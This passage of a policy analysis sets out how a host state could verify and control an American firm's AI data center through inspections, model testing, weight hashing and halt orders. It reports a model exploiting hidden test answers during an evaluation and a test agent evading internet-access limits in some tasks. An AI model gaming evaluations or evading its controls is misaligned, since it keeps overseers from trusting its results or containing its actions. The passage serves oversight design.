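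| Local board | Hardly | Promises from the parent company matter more |
| Power to halt | In changed form | The developer must promise to stop a named model |

### The building and the people in it

Site access needs the least adaptation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls on-site inspection an established way to check which chips a data center holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it ready to use now, but warns that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, an inspector could direct a walkthrough by video. She might ask a technician to go to row 14 and read out the serial numbers on the third rack. The company would have little chance to prepare, because she would choose the rack during the call. Neither method shows what the chips are computing. For that she needs the job records, which list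 who started each program and how many chips it ran on.

The host state can vet guards and technicians as it would at any sensitive site. Engineers in the United States who can log in as administrators will be harder to vet, because the host state cannot easily run background checks there. It could instead require the company to screen them and submit their names before they get accounts. Some mitigation agreements also keep the owner's nationals out of certain jobs. That term makes sense only if the host state suspects the owner, and here it would exclude the engineers who run the site.

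Incident-reporting requirements would carry over too, as long as the deadline runs from the first alert rather than from the day the company understands the cause.

Vendor approval would fail if a host state copied the Amitié letter's requirement of 45 days' notice for equipment changes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a 300-megawatt campus could hold about 300,000. If 5 percent of them failed each year, technicians would replace about 41 a day. The company should be free to replace equipment with the same kind, and should need approval only for a new operator, security contractor or large tenant.

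The company's security officer could keep the role that CFIUS gives such officers. The host state could add its own inspector, with a permanent office on the campus. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations full-time inspectors at American nuclear plants. A resident inspector would learn the site's routines and hear about trouble early. She might also grow too friendly with the staff, so the ministry should rotate the post.

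A third-party monitor is harder to find, because few firms can both audit door logs and test an AI model. The firms that can test models may also want the developer's goodwill for future work. The Project Texas draft partly addressed this problem by requiring the companies to put money in escrow every year for the separate inspector who would check Oracle's code review, which would have made it harder for them to punish an unfavorable report by withholding payment.

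### Tests in place of code review

Huawei's base stations did what programmers had written, mistakes included, so inspectors could learn a lot from the source code. An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The training code specifies only how to adjust them as the computers process the training data. If a developer ran the same code once on medical textbooks and once on criminals' chat logs, it would get two very different models. An inspector who had read every line of the code still would not know how either model would answer a request for help with a nerve agent.

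Inspectors cannot yet read the answer from the weights either. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks in concepts people can understand, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Code inspection is still useful for the software around the model, such as programs that control logins, keep records and filter dangerous requests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could screen a developer's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the screening happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

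To learn about the model itself, inspectors have to give it tasks and watch what it does, so their results are statistical. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time on tasks like those. (A model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time.) Even so, a model that handles a million such requests a day could fail up to 10,000 times. The result also applies only to similar tasks, and a determined attacker will look for unusual ones.

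Scoring can matter as much as the number of tests. METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but the model kept finding shortcuts, such as hidden test answers. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An agreement that set a 100-hour limit without a scoring rule would lead to a dispute.

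### Matching the tested weights to the deployed weights

Tests are of little use if the company then runs a different model. Binary equivalence addressed this problem for Huawei's software, and a cryptographic hash can address it for model weights.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A check would work as follows:

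1. The testers compute the hash of the weights they tested, and the ministry records it.
2. When the data center loads the model, a program computes the hash of the weights it is loading.
3. An inspector compares the two. If they match, the weights are identical. If even one of the numbers has changed, they will not match.

Hashing the weights is simpler than checking binary equivalence because weights do not go through a build process. It is also fairly quick. At one gigabyte a second, hashing 2 terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, when the model starts, and attaches the hash to everything the model then produces.

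Companies often compress a model so that it needs less compute to run, and this changes its hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that a protected computer do the compression and publish a signed record linking the old hash to the new one. Inspectors should still test the compressed version, because it may behave slightly differently.

A bigger weakness is that a dishonest company could program its computers to report the registered hash while running something else. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can measure what it loads and sign the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that hashes can also be compared without such chips, but the comparison is easier to fake. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked only on single chips and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Those limits are serious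 for an agreement between rival powers, but with an allied company it might be enough for an inspector to bring her own hashing program and run it on machines she picks at random.

An auditor could also check remotely whether the company is serving the expected model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method in which she puts a set of questions to a trusted copy of the model many times and records how often it gives each answer. She then puts some of the same questions to the public service. If the spread of answers differs by more than a set amount, the company is probably serving a different model.

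Even if the weights truly match, a model can behave differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes how the company automatically sends many questions about biology and hacking to less capable models. Vetted customers can use Fable's underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, with some of those safeguards lifted. A hash of the weights alone might not distinguish the two. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a signed list that also includes hashes of the standing instructions and of the software that runs the model. A host state could add the safeguards to such a list, but not the websites an agent might visit, which change constantly.

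Later training, known as fine-tuning, changes the hash, so inspectors would know that the model was different but not whether it was more dangerous. A developer can also put the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged, so inspectors have to check both files. Inspectors can't tell from a match on one machine what other halls are running. For that, they can only compare the job records with surprise checks elsewhere on the campus.

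### The local board and the power to halt

A local board carries over poorly. Lawfare describes the planned board of TikTok's American data unit as reporting to CFIUS rather than ByteDance, but a host state that needs the parent company's test results gains more from terms that bind the parent directly.

Halting one data center seems comparatively simple, because its operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. But the model may still be running in many others. Customers can reach Claude Fable 5.2, for example, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service.

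On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both off for all customers to comply. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit that day to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Access returned on 1 July. The order stopped the models everywhere because the US government could command their developer. A minister in a middle power could not have achieved as much by cutting off one campus.

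The host state therefore needs the developer to promise to stop running a named model on the campus and, if ordered, to stop serving it to customers in the country, wherever the model runs. This is technically feasible, since Anthropic already lets customers pay 10 percent extra to have their queries processed only in the United States. The host could also ask for an older model as a fallback. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so a hospital with a fallback would have kept its service.

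### A 180-day inspection and the pace of releases

The Project Texas draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review of TikTok's code. The table shows how long after its predecessor each of five major 2026 AI models came out.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
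| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

The average gap between major releases is 67 days. A 180-day inspection of GPT-5.4 begun at its release on 5 March would have ended on 1 September. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and two days later it launched GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Smaller releases come faster. By 26 October OpenAI had released four more GPT-6 models, for a total of five in under eight weeks.

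A host state could still ask for some delay. GPT-5.6 came out after the American administration had asked OpenAI to postpone it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But a middle power cannot expect a developer to wait six months. Thirty days seems more realistic, because developers have already agreed to give American testers up to 30 days before a release, and the host's testers could work at the same time.

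### An agreement for the 300-megawatt campus

Suppose the energy minister and the American company now negotiate a full agreement for the campus and write it into a five-year operating licence. These are its main duties.

| What the company must do | Who checks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Admit inspectors at two days' notice, or at once after an incident, and give one of them an office | The ministry's inspectors | The minister withholds power for the second building |
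| Get approval before it gives anyone a key or an administrator's account, and cancel both on the day the person leaves | A security firm that the company pays and the ministry approves | $100,000 per person |
| Record every job that uses more than 1,000 chips, and hand over the records within a day of a request | The inspectors, by sampling | $1 million for each day late |
| Report break-ins, stolen passwords or weights, and models that evade their controls within three days of the first alert | The security firm and the resident inspector | $1 million for each day late |
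| Give testers 30 days with each newly trained model before it runs on more than 1,000 chips, and register hashes of its weights, instructions and safeguards | The ministry's testers | The ministry keeps the model off the campus |
| Stop a named model on the campus within 12 hours of an order and, if the order requires it, for customers in the country | The inspectors, with test queries | The company can lose its licence |

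Both the parent company and its local subsidiary sign the agreement. In return, the minister must give written reasons for any order, the company can appeal to a court, and the same terms apply to every AI site above 100 megawatts. The testing duty would not cover a dangerous experiment on a few hundred chips, so the reporting duty covers every model on the campus.

### A stolen password

One Monday, monitoring software flags a login to the campus from a country where the company has no staff. Engineers block the account within an hour. The account belonged to a contractor who left in January, and someone has stolen his password. The engineers want to find out what happened before they tell anyone, but the deadline runs from the alert, so they report on Wednesday with the cause still unclear.

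The resident inspector asks for the records, which show that the intruder used the account for nine days and copied 40 gigabytes of files. The main model's weights take up 2 terabytes, so the intruder can have at most 2 percent of them. The inspector then runs the hash checks. The weights match the register, so checking them alone would have found nothing wrong. The safeguards do not match, because the intruder switched off a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking.

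The company pays no fine for the report because it was on time. But the security firm finds 11 other accounts that belong to people who have left, and the company pays $100,000 for each of the 12 accounts, or $1.2 million in total. The inspectors cannot determine whether the same password worked on the company's computers in the United States, so they have to rely on what the parent tells them.

### A new model arrives

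On 1 May the company gives the ministry's testers a new model that it wants to run from 31 May. The testers try to misuse it, first with its safeguards on and then with them off. It performs well as a chatbot. As an agent, it gets around the limits on its internet access in 4 of 200 long tasks. The ministry lets the company run the model as a chatbot from 31 May, but not as an agent.

The company adds a monitor that cuts off such attempts. The testers repeat the 200 tasks and see no failures, although the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The ministry allows the agents from 12 June and asks for weekly reports on them.

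The company has been running the agents from Texas since 31 May, so the delay kept them off the campus but did not postpone the launch. It also produced a monitor that the company now uses everywhere. A site that earns $3 billion a year takes in about $8.2 million a day, so the 12-day delay could have cost up to $99 million if all its revenue depended on the agents. The real loss would be much smaller, because the chips could run other models.

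In July the company fine-tunes the model to write better code, and the hash changes. If every change required 30 days of tests, the company would stop making small improvements or stop reporting them. The Project Texas draft dealt with this by requiring Oracle to review changes to the phone app before users received them, but letting it review server changes up to 30 days afterwards. The minister's agreement could similarly let small updates start at once, with a short set of automatic tests the same day. If the model's scores on dangerous tasks rose by more than an agreed margin, the full 30 days of tests would apply.

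### Staff and cost

A team of 25, the size of the UK's Huawei centre in 2014, seems a reasonable start for one campus and one developer. The costs per person below are assumptions, with model testers costing twice as much as other staff because AI companies compete to hire them.

| | People | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 4 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Security engineers | 6 | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
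| Model testers | 12 | $500,000 | $6 million |
| Managers and lawyers | 3 | $250,000 | $0.75 million |
| Computing, tools and offices | | | $3 million |
| Total | 25 | | $12.25 million |

Two of the four site inspectors would be on the campus every working day, which leaves cover for holidays and emergencies. The testers would form two teams of six. With a major release every 67 days and 30 days of testing for each, one team would be busy for about 160 days a year. The other could handle small updates, unreleased models and incidents.

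The total is about 0.4 percent of the site's annual revenue. If testers cost $1 million each, the total would rise to about $18 million. The company could pay this, as Huawei did, but into an account the ministry controls. The company would also have its own compliance costs, which the table leaves out.

The ministry may find it harder to hire staff than to fund them. At the Huawei centre's rate of eight recruits in nine months, hiring 25 people would take more than two years, so the ministry should start before construction begins. It could also drop the British rule that every inspector be a citizen with the highest clearance, at least for testers who never handle secrets. Three host states could share the testers and their equipment, which would cut each country's bill to about $6 million and leave each with only 13 people to hire on its own.
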